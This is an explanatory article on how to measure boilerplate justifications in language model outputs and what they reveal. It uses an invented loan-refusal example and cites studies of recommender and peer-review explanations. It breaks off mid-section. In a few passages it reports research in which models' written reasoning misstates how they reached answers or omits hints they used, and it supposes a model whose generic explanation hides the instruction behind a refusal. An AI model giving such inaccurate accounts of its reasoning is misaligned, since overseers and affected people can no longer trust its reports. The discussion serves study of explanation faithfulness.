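# Boilerplate justifications in language model outputs: how to measure them and what they show about comprehension

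## What a boilerplate justification is and why it raises doubts

Language models are programs that continue text, and people now ask them for reasons as well as answers, such as why a loan application failed, which of two essays is better, or whether a lie is excusable. Text in which a model gives reasons for an answer is an *explanation*, or rationale, and it can come before or after the answer. The question, document or situation the model is given is the *case*, or input. Many explanations are *boilerplate*, meaning that they would fit many cases equally well because they use no fact that sets the current case apart. A reader who sees the same paragraph for the tenth time tends to conclude that the model has not understood the cases. A small invented example helps show what that conclusion assumes.

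### Four refused loans

Suppose a lender uses a language model to decide loan applications, and the model refuses four of them. Applicant 1 has missed three payments on an earlier loan. Applicant 2 started a new job two months ago, applicant 3 has debts at 60% of income, and applicant 4 gave an address that the lender could not verify. Each of these facts is decisive, because under the lender's rules the same application would have been approved without it. The model might give any of three sets of explanations for the refusals.

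| Applicant | Decisive fact | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | three missed payments | The application does not meet our lending standards. | Refused because of three missed payments. | The overall profile falls short of requirements. |
| 2 | two months in the job | The application does not meet our lending standards. | Refused because of two months in the job. | On balance, lending here would carry too much risk. |
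| 3 | debts at 60% of income | The application does not meet our lending standards. | Refused because of debts at 60% of income. | After weighing every factor, we cannot approve this request. |
| 4 | an unverified address | The application does not meet our lending standards. | Refused because of an unverified address. | Several considerations together point towards refusal. |

Set A is the plainest form of boilerplate. Set B is a *filled template*, a fixed sentence pattern completed with the facts of the case. Set C is a *reworded generality*. No two of its sentences share a word, and none contains a fact about anyone.

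Whether the wording of a set of explanations varies from case to case is a separate question from whether the content depends on the case. The explanations in set B look formulaic but are specific, so if someone shuffled them, a reader could match them to the right applicants using the files. That wouldn't be possible with set C, where the wording is diverse but the content is generic.

That last claim assumes that if the lender runs the same application ten times, sets A and B come out identical each time, while the model behind set C picks one of its four sentences at random, whoever the applicant is. The pairing of applicants with set C sentences in the table is therefore accidental. Otherwise set C would work as a code, because a clerk who noticed that applicant 4 always gets "several considerations" could recognise the applicant from it, even though the phrase is empty.

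Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, draw a similar distinction for models that learn multi-step tasks by trial and error. They separate *within-input diversity*, which is how much a model's reasoning varies across repeated runs on the same case, from *input dependence*, which is how much can be inferred about the case from the reasoning. They measure input dependence with approximations to *mutual information*, the amount, in bits or nats, by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Set A is low on both. Set B has no within-input diversity and high input dependence. Set C has within-input diversity but no input dependence. When training drives a model's reasoning into that last state, Wang and colleagues call it *template collapse* and describe the output as "diverse but input-agnostic boilerplate". A model high on both measures would mention the missed payments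 in different words each time.

Real explanations include both kinds. Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua (2026), in *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models*, studied models that predict whether a shopper will redeem a coupon and write a short reason in the shopper's voice. Among models trained to write the reason first, the three most common openings covered 19% of 2,000 explanations for a South-East Asian grocer and 33% of 2,318 for American households. Most of these openings were about price sensitivity, regardless of who the shopper was. The strongest predictor in the Asian data was the shopper's past redemption rate, which only 17% of the explanations mentioned. In the American data it was the campaign's track record, which only 0.2% mentioned. Another model, trained on the American task itself with the answer first, also reused certain openings, but those cited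 the track record, which makes them much closer to set B.

Set B also fits American lending law best. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule on refusal notices, *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, requires a lender who turns somebody down to give specific reasons on request, and a reference to the lender's internal standards or policies is insufficient. Set A would fail this requirement, and set C presumably would too. The first sample form in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* is a checklist, with boxes for delinquent obligations, length of employment, excessive obligations in relation to income and a residence that the lender could not verify. All four invented applicants would find their reason on it. Thousands of people can receive the same few phrases and still learn something from their letters.

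### How a model comes to write its reasons

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it computes how probable each possible next token is given all the text so far, picks one and adds it to the text. When a model refuses a loan application, it produces both the word "refused" and the explanation this way. If the explanation comes second, the text before it already contains the application and the word "refused", and the model continues with words that its training has made likely after such a beginning. Those words may be about missed payments, or they may be a stock phrase about lending standards that suits every refusal.

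Nothing in the loop requires the explanation to report how the model arrived at "refused". *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that explanations and predictions come from the same process, and that the model has no access to information about that process when it explains itself. The second claim may be a little too strong, because in most current models later tokens draw on internal results that the model computed for earlier ones. An accurate report is therefore possible in principle, but not guaranteed.

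*Written reasoning*, or chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a model produces before its answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* traces it to 2022, when researchers found that models answered simple logic and maths problems better if they were given worked examples or just asked to think step by step. Since OpenAI's o1 model of 2024, developers have trained models to write such text without being asked and to use it as input. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example. To find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm, the model writes out Pythagoras's theorem, gets 13 cm for the third side and adds the three sides to get 30 cm. Because this text comes before the answer, it can help produce it, unlike an explanation written afterwards. It is natural to read the text as a record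 of the calculation.

A model's written reasoning need not match the computation that produced its answer, and Barez and colleagues collect experiments in which it doesn't. Lindsey and colleagues traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku while it added 36 and 59, and found something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size working alongside features that did the addition. The model's explanation instead described the digit-by-digit carrying taught at school. Arcuschin and colleagues found models that make a mistake in one step and then use the right value in a later one without mentioning the correction. For example, a model might give the long side of a triangle as 16 in one line and use the correct value, 13, in the next. Chen and colleagues included an answer in the question as a hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

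Researchers disagree about how much such results prove. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) treats an explanation as a compressed account, so an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete but not unfaithful. According to studies cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it for the task, but can also continue long after the model has settled on its answer. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the company's model reasons as a human would, and attributed one set of critical findings to a quirk of now-obsolete models. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute grants that written reasoning improves answers, but says the text is not necessarily faithful and that much of it can be removed. The loan example requires only the modest claim that the sentence accompanying a refusal is not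 automatically a record of what led to it.

### Input dependence, faithfulness, correctness and comprehension

These four are easy to run together, and each can occur without the other three.

Input dependence is a property of a justification's text, so a justification can be specific to a case and still misstate the reasons for the decision. Suppose a model rejects a sound application because of the applicant's surname and writes "Refused because of the flat above the bakery". The sentence fits only that applicant, but the reason it gives is false. In a less extreme example from *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) gave a small language model the measured influences behind a credit-scoring system's verdict on one applicant and had it write a summary for loan officers. The summary contained plenty of case facts, including the applicant's age, income, home ownership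 status and plan to fund a venture. But it presented all four as raising the risk, although by the measurements age, income and the venture plan lowered it, and it omitted the size of the loan, which mattered most. This is a single audited case, so it gives no rate of failure, and the language model was describing another system's decision.

An explanation is *faithful* if it names what actually determined the answer. A program that refuses every application and writes "We refuse every application" is faithful, even though it gives everyone the same text and comprehends nothing. The CFPB's rule requires stated reasons to be faithful as well as specific, since they must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. The CFPB also warns lenders against ticking the closest reason on the form when they used some other factor. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*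 (2026) applies a similar standard to models that explain people's choices, arguing that a coherent rationale does not by itself show that the explanation tracks the source of the decision.

Models can be bad at identifying what influences their predictions. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) had four small open models predict whether borrowers would repay. They also asked each model whether each of 12 features, taken on its own, would have a positive, neutral or negative impact, then estimated the features' real influence by varying the inputs. The stated and measured effects matched for 3 to 8 of the 12 features, depending on the model and the prompt, while random guessing would match 4. The questions were about features in general, so this is indirect evidence about the explanation of any single refusal.

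*Correctness* is whether the answer meets the standard of the task, here the lender's rules. The program that refuses everybody is correct about all four applicants in the example, and it could print set A under its refusals without reading a file. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models that judge which of two answers is better and give a brief reason. For the correct verdicts on a hard subset of the comparisons, another model checked whether the reason identified the relevant error or criterion or merely restated the verdict. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasons passed 83.3% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash's 44.4%, so more than half of Flash's correct verdicts on this subset came with a reason that failed this check.

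*Comprehension* is the ability to pick out and correctly use the facts that matter in a case, including when the case changes. A model that comprehends loan applications would approve applicant 1 if the missed payments were removed from the file, but would not change its decision because of a new telephone number. The word has broader senses, but people can test for this one. Because comprehension is an ability, a model can have it without showing it. If a model that comprehends loan applications is instructed to refuse everyone and cite lending standards, it will turn down a sound application with the sentence from set A. Its answer will be wrong, and its generic explanation will conceal the instruction that caused the refusal.

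### The inference from repeated wording

The suspicious reader's reasoning can now go into three statements:

1. The model explains different cases in the same words.
2. So it did not use the differences between the cases in reaching its answers. *(First step that needs evidence.)*
3. So it did not understand the cases. *(Second step that needs evidence.)*

Statement 1 is an observation that anyone with a collection of explanations can check, once they decide what "the same words" means. Set A satisfies it under any definition. The explanations in set B repeat the same opening but do name the differences. Set C doesn't satisfy it if "the same words" is taken literally, but its explanations are as uninformative as those in set A.

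Statement 2 infers how the model produced the answer from the text it wrote. This inference assumes that the explanation is faithful, so that a fact missing from the explanation was also missing from the decision. We can test this by checking whether the answers change when the facts do. Statement 3 infers what the model is able to do from what it did in these cases. Testing that requires checking how the model handles cases in which the decisive facts are different, and whether it can use those facts when the task can't be done without them.

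## Counting repeated wording

Whether a model counts as repeating an explanation across different cases depends on how similar two explanations must be to match. Some measures require every character to be the same, while others require only a similar meaning.

### From identical sentences to similar meanings

The *unique sentence ratio* is the number of different explanations divided by the number of cases. Set A uses one sentence for four applicants and scores 1/4. Sets B and C both score 1, so the ratio doesn't distinguish explanations that use the applicants' facts from explanations that use none. Trivial differences can also change the ratio. If the lender's software adds a file number to each letter, set A's score rises from 1/4 to 1.

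*Edit distance* allows for small differences of that sort. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions, usually of single characters, that turns one text into another. A researcher lists templates, fills their gaps with the details of each case, and flags every explanation within a chosen distance of a template. The results depend on which templates are listed. If the list includes "Refused because of [fact]", the method flags all of set B, but it misses set C until somebody notices its four sentences and adds them. The distance also doesn't reflect which characters differ, so inserting "not" counts as only four edits even though it reverses a sentence's meaning.

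Counting word sequences requires no list. An *n-gram* is a run of n consecutive words, and *distinct-n* is the number of different n-grams in a collection divided by the total number of n-grams. Set B has 18 different words among its 28, so its distinct-1 is 0.64. Set C never repeats a word, so its distinct-1 is 1. B scores as more repetitive because all its sentences open with "Refused because of", even though only B uses the facts. Neither set repeats a four-word sequence, so they tie on distinct-4.

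A distinct-n score depends on which texts are counted. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) and *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) both compute distinct-n over ten outputs for the same prompt, which measures within-input diversity. Ten runs on applicant 1 would give set B a distinct-1 of only 0.1 because the model would write the same six words each time, but that low score would not indicate boilerplate.

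Other scores compare explanations two at a time. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order and compares its length with theirs, while Self-BLEU scores the n-grams of the other texts against each text in turn. Self-repetition counts how many other explanations contain each four-word sequence. Comparing pairs is slow because 50,000 texts make about 1.25 billion pairs. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) estimates that pairwise scores would take 48 to 800 hours on a collection of roughly that size.

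The same paper recommends the *compression ratio* as a fast alternative. To calculate it, one joins all the explanations into one text, compresses that text with gzip, and divides the original size by the compressed size. Gzip replaces a repeated string with a pointer to its earlier occurrence, so more repetition means a higher ratio. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) applies the ratio to the arguments that models give for particular values. The ratio shares the weakness of distinct-n because it responds to repeated strings. Set B's common opening compresses well, while set C hardly compresses. Gzip also searches only the previous 32 kilobytes, or about 5,000 words, so it misses a stock sentence that recurs at longer intervals.

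The meaning of a published compression ratio depends on which size is the numerator. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) divides the compressed size by the original, so a higher number means less repetition. Machine-written texts scored 0.587 and human ones 0.541, so the machine texts were less repetitive by this measure. However, the paper appears to compress each text separately, and a score calculated that way doesn't reflect sentences that are repeated only across texts.

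A model can also repeat the grammar of a sentence while changing the words. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) label every word with its part of speech, such as noun or adjective. They define a template as a sequence of labels that recurs at least a set number of times, and they look for sequences of 4 to 8 labels. The phrases "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" fit one template, though they share only the word "a". In practice, the researchers keep the 100 most common sequences and report the share of texts that contain at least one.

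In the loan example, "Refused because of three" and "Refused because of two" are both labelled verb, preposition, preposition, number. If a sequence of labels counts as a template once it occurs twice, half of set B contains a four-label template. Set C contains none, so B still scores as more formulaic by this method.

| Measure | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique sentence ratio | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
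| Distinct-1 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 1 |
| Distinct-2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Distinct-4 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Average ROUGE-L between pairs (high = repetitive) | 1 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Share with a four-label grammatical template | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Counting grammatical templates reveals differences in variety that word counts miss. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) measured variety with Shannon entropy, which is higher when a text spreads its choices evenly over many types. For grammatical constructions, human news text scored 3.342 and the models scored between 3.221 and 3.284. For words, only one model was less varied than the human writers.

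*Embedding similarity* is the loosest measure. A neural network turns each explanation into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with related meanings get similar embeddings. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, averaged over all pairs. This is the first measure that could rate set C as more repetitive than set B, since C's sentences all mean roughly the same thing. But all eight sentences are about refusing credit, and that shared topic may hide the difference. A related score, BERTScore, compares embeddings word by word. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, it barely distinguished human-written from model-written news summaries.

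A more direct approach is to group explanations that mean the same thing and count the groups. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) builds on a framework that does this for answers to open-ended questions and also scores their quality. Applied to the loans, it would plausibly put all of set C into one group and split set B into four, so C would score 1/4 and B would score 1. However, someone has to judge which explanations are equivalent, and according to *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025), people rating diversity often confuse variety with quality. That paper uses a language model as the rater instead, with separate instructions for variety of form and variety of content.

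### Templates in human explanations

People also write formulaic explanations. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) paid online workers to explain about 570,000 judgements on pairs of sentences. The first sentence in each pair (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" contradicts "An adult is walking away, empty-handed", and a worker explained that holding a stick means using one's hands.

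Many workers copied both sentences in full into a template such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]". Camburu and colleagues considered this uninformative. They listed such templates (56, by a later count), flagged every explanation with an edit distance of less than 10 from any of them, and had the flagged 11% rewritten.

These rejected explanations complicate the contrast between sets B and C. They were full of facts about the case, and anyone could have matched them to the right pair of sentences, but they didn't pick out the detail that settled the question. A filled template is informative only if it is filled with the right fact. A lender who wrote "Refused because of" and pasted in the whole application would not have explained the refusal.

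Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) report in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations* that even after the rewriting, the explanations largely follow templates specific to each of the three labels, such as "One cannot X and Y simultaneously" for contradictions. Nobody had told the workers to write that way, but there are few ways to say that two sentences contradict each other. Camburu and colleagues call the templates "a natural consequence of the task" and of the underlying dataset.

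A template of this kind reveals the label. When Camburu and colleagues trained a network to guess the label from the explanation alone, it was right for 96.83% of the test pairs. A network that saw only the hypothesis found the right label for 66 of 100 test pairs, but another, trained to write explanations from the hypothesis alone, scored only 6.83 out of 100 for correctness. A correct explanation therefore required information from the case as well as the template.

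Some good explanations can be reused word for word. "A dog is an animal" can fully explain why one sentence implies another, and it will do so again whenever a dog in the premise becomes an animal in the hypothesis. The unique sentence ratio penalises a writer for repeating such an explanation.

In *Teach Me to Explain*, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) argue against discarding all template-like explanations. They recommend first finding out how people explain a given task without being given a format, and keeping the template structure if it is natural. This seems right for e-SNLI, but their review also contains a clear case of human boilerplate. In CoS-E, a dataset of explanations for common-sense questions, the sentence "rivers flow trough valleys" [sic] appears as the explanation for 529 of 10,962 questions. Wiegreffe and Marasović say a single worker probably wrote it. This person most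 likely wanted to finish quickly, so the repetition tells us little about whether they could understand the questions.

### Identical and unique recommendations

Some recommender systems add a sentence explaining each recommendation. Li, Zhang and Chen (2021), in *Personalized Transformer for Explainable Recommendation*, trained models to write such sentences from reviews of restaurants on Yelp, films on Amazon and hotels on TripAdvisor. A standard transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, received only a user ID and an item ID. It wrote practically the same sentence for every pair on a given site, with a unique sentence ratio of 0.01 on Yelp and 0.00 on the other two. The researchers' own model, PETER, had an extra training task that tied the IDs to words. Its ratio was 0.13 on Yelp, 0.29 on Amazon and 0.08 on TripAdvisor, so most of its sentences were still repeats.

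A competing system, ACMLM, had a unique sentence ratio of 0.94 to 0.96. Li and colleagues also checked whether each explanation mentioned the feature that the user had written about, such as the rooms or the price. ACMLM's explanations did so 5% to 10% of the time. Those from PETER+, a version of PETER with a unique sentence ratio of only 0.25 to 0.46, did so 77% to 89% of the time. PETER+ had an advantage, because its input included the feature to write about. Even so, anyone who compared the two systems only by unique sentence ratio would have chosen the one whose explanations rarely mentioned the right feature.

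Ma, Ren and Huang (2024), in *XRec*, connected a large language model to a recommender and got ratios of 1.000 on Amazon books, 1.000 on Yelp and 0.999 on Google reviews. These ratios are weak evidence for the unprecedented degree of personalisation they claim, as their own results for PETER suggest. On Yelp, PETER scored 0.875 in their comparison, against 0.13 in the original paper. Ma and colleagues used a different selection of Yelp data, had a language model rewrite the reviews that served as training examples, and allowed explanations of up to 50 words, where the original limit was 15.

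Length alone could account for much of such a jump. Suppose two explanations have a 90% chance of agreeing at each word, independently of the other words. They will be identical about 25% of the time if they are 13 words long, but only about 0.5% of the time if they are 50 words long. A model that writes longer explanations therefore has to be much more repetitive to produce exact copies as often.

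*FIRE* (Sani, Meskin and colleagues, 2025) included human writing in its comparison. User reviews scored 0.98 on all three sites that Li and colleagues had used, and PETER again scored poorly, at 0.08 to 0.31. The paper's own system, also called FIRE, identifies the features that most influenced the recommender's prediction and has a language model turn them into an explanation. It scored 0.91 to 0.99.

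| Explanations | Reported by | Length in words | Unique sentence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Li and colleagues | up to 15 | 0.00–0.01 |
| PETER | Li and colleagues | up to 15 | 0.08–0.29 |
| PETER | Ma and colleagues | up to 50 | 0.48–0.88 |
| XRec | Ma and colleagues | up to 50 | 0.999–1.000 |
| FIRE | Sani and colleagues | 20–30 | 0.91–0.99 |
| Human reviews | Sani and colleagues | about 13 on average | 0.98 |

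FIRE's sample explanations reuse phrases across different sentences, despite a ratio of 0.99. In one, a hotel's "attentive concierge and spacious bathrooms" ensure "reliable service and comfort", and another recommendation offers "reliable service and spacious bathrooms". On TripAdvisor, FIRE's explanations named the same hotel feature as the user's review only 24% of the time. This is a rough check, since Sani and colleagues themselves argue that a review needn't reflect the recommender's reasons, but it shows that unique wording doesn't guarantee that an explanation matches the user's review.

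### Length, temperature and the choice of cases

Longer explanations raise the unique sentence ratio because they are less likely to be exact copies, but they tend to lower distinct-n because longer texts reuse words more often. If the lender adds "You may appeal within thirty days" to every letter in set B, the set's distinct-1 falls from 0.64 to 0.46, although the reasons do not change.

A variant called expectation-adjusted distinct corrects for this. It divides the number of different n-grams by the number expected from random draws, V × (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^N), where N is the number of n-grams in the text and V is the number of possible ones. The correction matters for single words. With a vocabulary of 50,000, random draws would yield about 43,000 different words in a text of 100,000 words. For pairs of words, V is 2.5 billion, so random draws would almost never repeat and the correction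 has almost no effect.

Differences in text length can reverse conclusions about repetition. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, news articles by journalists looked more repetitive than GPT-4's summaries of them, with compression ratios of 2.62 and 2.36, but the articles averaged 452 words and the summaries 55. After the researchers cut all the texts to the same length, the articles scored 2.27 and GPT-4's summaries 2.29, while Llama-2 went from second most repetitive of the six models to clearly the most repetitive, at 2.96. Length affects counts of grammatical templates just as much. Shaib and colleagues found at least one six-label template in 98.2% of GPT-4o's film summaries and 46.4% of the human ones, but the rates per word were nearly equal, at 0.041 and 0.040 templates.

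However, models do not always look repetitive after adjusting for text length. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) compared model texts averaging 466 words with human texts averaging 273. One of its measures allows for this difference by calculating the variety of words within a moving window of fixed size. On that measure, the model texts were still more varied, scoring 43.0 against 38.5 for the human texts.

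*Temperature* is a setting that controls how often a model picks a token other than the most probable one. At zero the model always picks the most probable token, and higher values make the others more likely. When all the inputs are identical, temperature almost entirely determines how much the outputs vary. Shaib and colleagues had the model OLMo-7B write texts from an empty prompt. At temperature zero the compression ratio of the grammatical labels was 702.8, as one would expect if the model wrote the same text over and over. With ordinary random sampling it was 5.81. When the model summarised reviews of different films, the share of summaries with a template stayed between about 96% and 98% at every temperature they tried. Raising the temperature may change the words in a text but keep the same sentence patterns.

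The number of cases also matters, and set C got perfect scores because it has only four. The model that produced it picks one of four sentences at random, and it happened to pick a different one each time. On average, it would produce 2.7 different sentences for four applicants, a ratio of 0.68. For 1,000 applicants, it could still produce only four, so its ratio would be no higher than 0.004.

Similar cases call for similar explanations. If all 1,000 applicants had missed three payments, the model behind set B would write the same sentence 1,000 times and be right each time. Medical evidence reviews, for example, follow set conventions. Shaib and colleagues found six-label templates in 83.3% of reviews written by people for Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical research, and in an average of 88.3% of model-written reviews. A high template rate in such reviews is therefore weak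 evidence about the writer.

A fair comparison therefore needs human explanations of the same cases, written to the same length, with the same number from each source. The reviews in the FIRE comparison don't fully meet this standard. Thousands of customers wrote them about their own experiences, in about half as many words as FIRE used, and none of them was trying to explain a recommendation. For the loans, the right baseline would be letters from an experienced loan officer, who would probably write something close to set B. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* includes a better-matched comparison. People wrote stories of about 370 words alone, with the help of GPT-3, or with a later version of it trained to follow instructions. The compression ratios were 2.90, 2.94 and 3.06, and the three groups ranked in the same order on the paper's other scores. These differences are small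 and can't be due to length.

With such controls, the scores are useful for comparing whole systems. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) compared three types of diversity score, based on word sequences, embeddings and a language model's judgement, across five ways of generating creative text. They agreed moderately on which methods produced more varied output, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.67. They agreed less about individual outputs, so a poor score on one measure is weak evidence against a single explanation.

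Even with controls on length and sampling, these measures cannot check whether an explanation fits its case, because none of them uses information about the cases. If a clerk sent set B's letters to the wrong applicants, so that applicant 1 read about an unverified address and applicant 4 about missed payments, every score in this section would stay the same.

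## Matching explanations to the cases they came from

A reader who has the files can catch the swapped letters in set B. With the names covered, the reader can still match each letter to the file it describes, and the matches for applicants 1 and 4 will disagree with the covered names. With sets A and C, the reader can only guess, and will match one letter in four correctly on average. The test separates set B from set C because it compares explanations with cases instead of with each other.

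### Shuffling reviews between papers

Peer reviews suit such a test because each one lists reasons for accepting or rejecting a paper, and several people usually review the same paper independently. *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared human reviews with comments by OpenAI's GPT-4 on 3,096 papers from 15 Nature family journals and 1,709 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. An automated pipeline extracted the separate points from each review and identified which of GPT-4's points a human reviewer had also made. For the Nature journals, 30.85% of GPT-4's comments on a paper matched a comment by a given human reviewer of that paper. Two human reviewers matched each other about as often, at 28.58%.

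GPT-4's comments might have overlapped with human reviews because they were generic enough to suit any paper. To test this, Liang and colleagues paired its comments on each Nature paper with human reviews of a different paper from the same journal and subject category. Generic comments would overlap just as much after this shuffle, but the overlap fell to 0.43%. For ICLR it fell from 39.23% to 3.91%. The overlap probably stayed higher for ICLR because all its papers are about machine learning, so the same advice applies to many of them.

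GPT-4's comments were therefore not interchangeable. The evidence about any single comment is weaker, because the test only counts comments that match a human one. About 42% of GPT-4's comments on the Nature papers matched no comment from the paper's human reviewers, and some of these could be pure boilerplate. If a model added "please discuss the broader implications" to every review and human reviewers never asked for that, the sentence would match nothing before or after the shuffle.

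GPT-4's comments did concentrate on certain topics. People sorted a sample of the ICLR comments into 11 types, and GPT-4 commented on the implications of the research 7.27 times as often as human reviewers did. It asked for experiments on more datasets 2.19 times as often. Human reviewers commented on novelty 10.69 times as often as GPT-4, and they asked 6.71 times as often for ablation experiments, which remove one part of a system to see what it contributes.

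A reviewer can raise the same topics in every review and still make specific comments. If the reviewer asks every author for more data and names a suitable dataset each time, the request follows a template, but a reader could still match it to the paper. Of 308 researchers who received GPT-4's comments on their papers, 14% found them more specific than those of many human reviewers, and 17.3% found them about as specific. Another 32.9% found them less specific than many but more specific than some. The remaining third or so presumably found them less specific still.

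### More recent AI reviews

Reviews that venues received give a sense of how much overlap between papers is normal. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) had four language models extract the criticisms from such reviews and group those that named the same problem. Some of the reviews were partly or wholly machine-written. Depending on the model, two reviews of the same paper shared 10.9% to 14.8% of their criticisms, and reviews of different papers shared 0.4% to 1.0%, so 3% to 7% of the overlap remained when the papers differed. By the same calculation, about 1% of GPT-4's overlap remained for the Nature journals and 10% for ICLR. This comparison is rough because the two studies matched criticisms differently, but it gives no sign that GPT-4's comments were unusually generic for the Nature journals.

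A simpler method compares the wording of whole reviews. In *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), an AI-written review and a human review of the same paper shared slightly fewer words than two human reviews of the same paper, but many more than human reviews of different papers. BERTScore was similar for same-paper and different-paper pairs, so it would make a poor matching test.

For *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) generated reviews of 60 ICLR 2026 papers with GPT-5.1 and Claude. They then measured the cosine similarity between embeddings of reviews of different papers, which averaged 0.470 for human reviewers, 0.553 for Claude and 0.646 for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 used the phrase "if not, can you comment on" in its reviews of 13.3% of the papers, and Claude used "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7%. No phrase in the human reviews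 reached 1%.

These figures show a good deal of repetition, but not how much the reviews depend on the papers. A repeated phrase such as "How does the method handle" can introduce a question about a detail that only one paper has. Similarity between reviews of different papers also has to be compared with similarity between reviews of the same paper, which was 0.811 for human reviewers and 0.882 for the AI reviewers together. Same-paper similarity was higher than different-paper similarity by 0.34 for humans, about 0.33 for Claude and about 0.24 for GPT-5.1. By this crude measure, all three wrote reviews that depended on the paper, though GPT-5.1's depended on it less. In the 75,800 reviews that ICLR 2026 received, the gap between AI-generated and other reviews was much smaller, with an average similarity of 0.486 for reviews that a detector labelled as fully AI-generated and 0.467 for the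 rest.

Experts can also judge criticisms one at a time. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 Nature-family papers for correctness, significance and evidence. GPT-5.2's criticisms met all three standards 60.0% of the time, compared with 48.2% for those of each paper's top-rated human reviewer. The AI reviewers had to support their criticisms with quotations. One objected that a calculation would fail on nearly redundant data and quoted the line of the authors' code that caused the problem, so nobody could reuse the criticism for another paper.

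Kim and colleagues also found that pairs of AI reviewers overlapped on 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers. This overlap isn't a sign of boilerplate, because each pair was reviewing the same paper and may have noticed the same real flaw. But an editor who uses three AI reviewers will get less variety than from three people, even if every comment is specific.

A review can also be detailed without giving a useful verdict. Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, scored ICLR reviews on how fine-grained their language was, with lower scores for finer detail. GPT-5 averaged 60.7 and human reviewers 68.4, although GPT-5 also wrote over seven times as many words. Another model, Llama 4 Scout, raised 22% of the concerns that human reviewers considered essential, so its criticisms had some connection to the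 papers. But it gave accepted papers an average score of 8.00 and rejected papers 8.03, which means its scores carried almost no information about which papers the conference accepted.

Recent models still have stock emphases in their reviews, though the topics have changed. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), three recent models criticized papers for missing baseline comparisons more often than human reviewers did, while human reviewers more often raised computing costs. Human reviews have flaws too, so they are not a perfectly specific standard for comparison. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) selected 22,467 ICLR 2025 reviews for an AI system to check for vague comments, misunderstandings and unprofessional remarks. The system found nothing to improve in only 2,692 of them, though it may have flagged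 too much.

### Input dependence in bits

All these overlap percentages depend on what the human reviewers happened to write. Information theory offers a measure that needs no human texts. Its basic quantity is *entropy*, written H, the uncertainty about an outcome. For n equally likely outcomes, the entropy in bits is the base-2 logarithm of n. Identifying one of four equally likely applicants takes 2 bits, or two yes-or-no questions.

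Let X be the case and Z the explanation. Wang and colleagues start from a standard identity:

H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X)

H(Z) measures the total variety of the explanations across all cases. I(X;Z), the mutual information between case and explanation, measures input dependence. H(Z|X), the uncertainty about the explanation that remains once the case is known, measures within-input diversity. Variety in the explanations therefore comes from differences between cases, variation between runs on the same case, or both.

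Wang and colleagues name four regimes based on which of the two terms is high. The loan example illustrates three of them. For the fourth, suppose a model states the same facts as set B but chooses at random between two wordings for each.

| Explanations | Total variety, in bits | Input dependence | Within-input diversity | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 0 | 0 | 0 | Low-entropy collapse |
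| Set B | 2 | 2 | 0 | Compressed reasoning |
| Set C | 2 | 0 | 2 | Template collapse |
| Set B's facts, two wordings each | 3 | 2 | 1 | Diverse reasoning |

Sets B and C have the same total variety, so no measure based only on how much the texts differ from each other can distinguish them.

Real models often fall somewhere between sets A and B. If the model behind set B wrote the proper reason half the time and set A's sentence the other half, whoever the applicant was, a letter would identify the applicant half the time and provide no useful information otherwise. The input dependence would then be 1 bit instead of 2. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that if a model replaces a share α of its output with text drawn from a source that does not depend on the case, the mutual information falls to at most (1 − α) times its previous value.

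### Estimating it from the model's own probabilities

The bits in the table are easy to calculate because the lender's model can produce only a few sentences. For ordinary explanations, nobody can list all the possible texts and their probabilities. Wang and colleagues instead use the probabilities that the model assigns to the texts it wrote.

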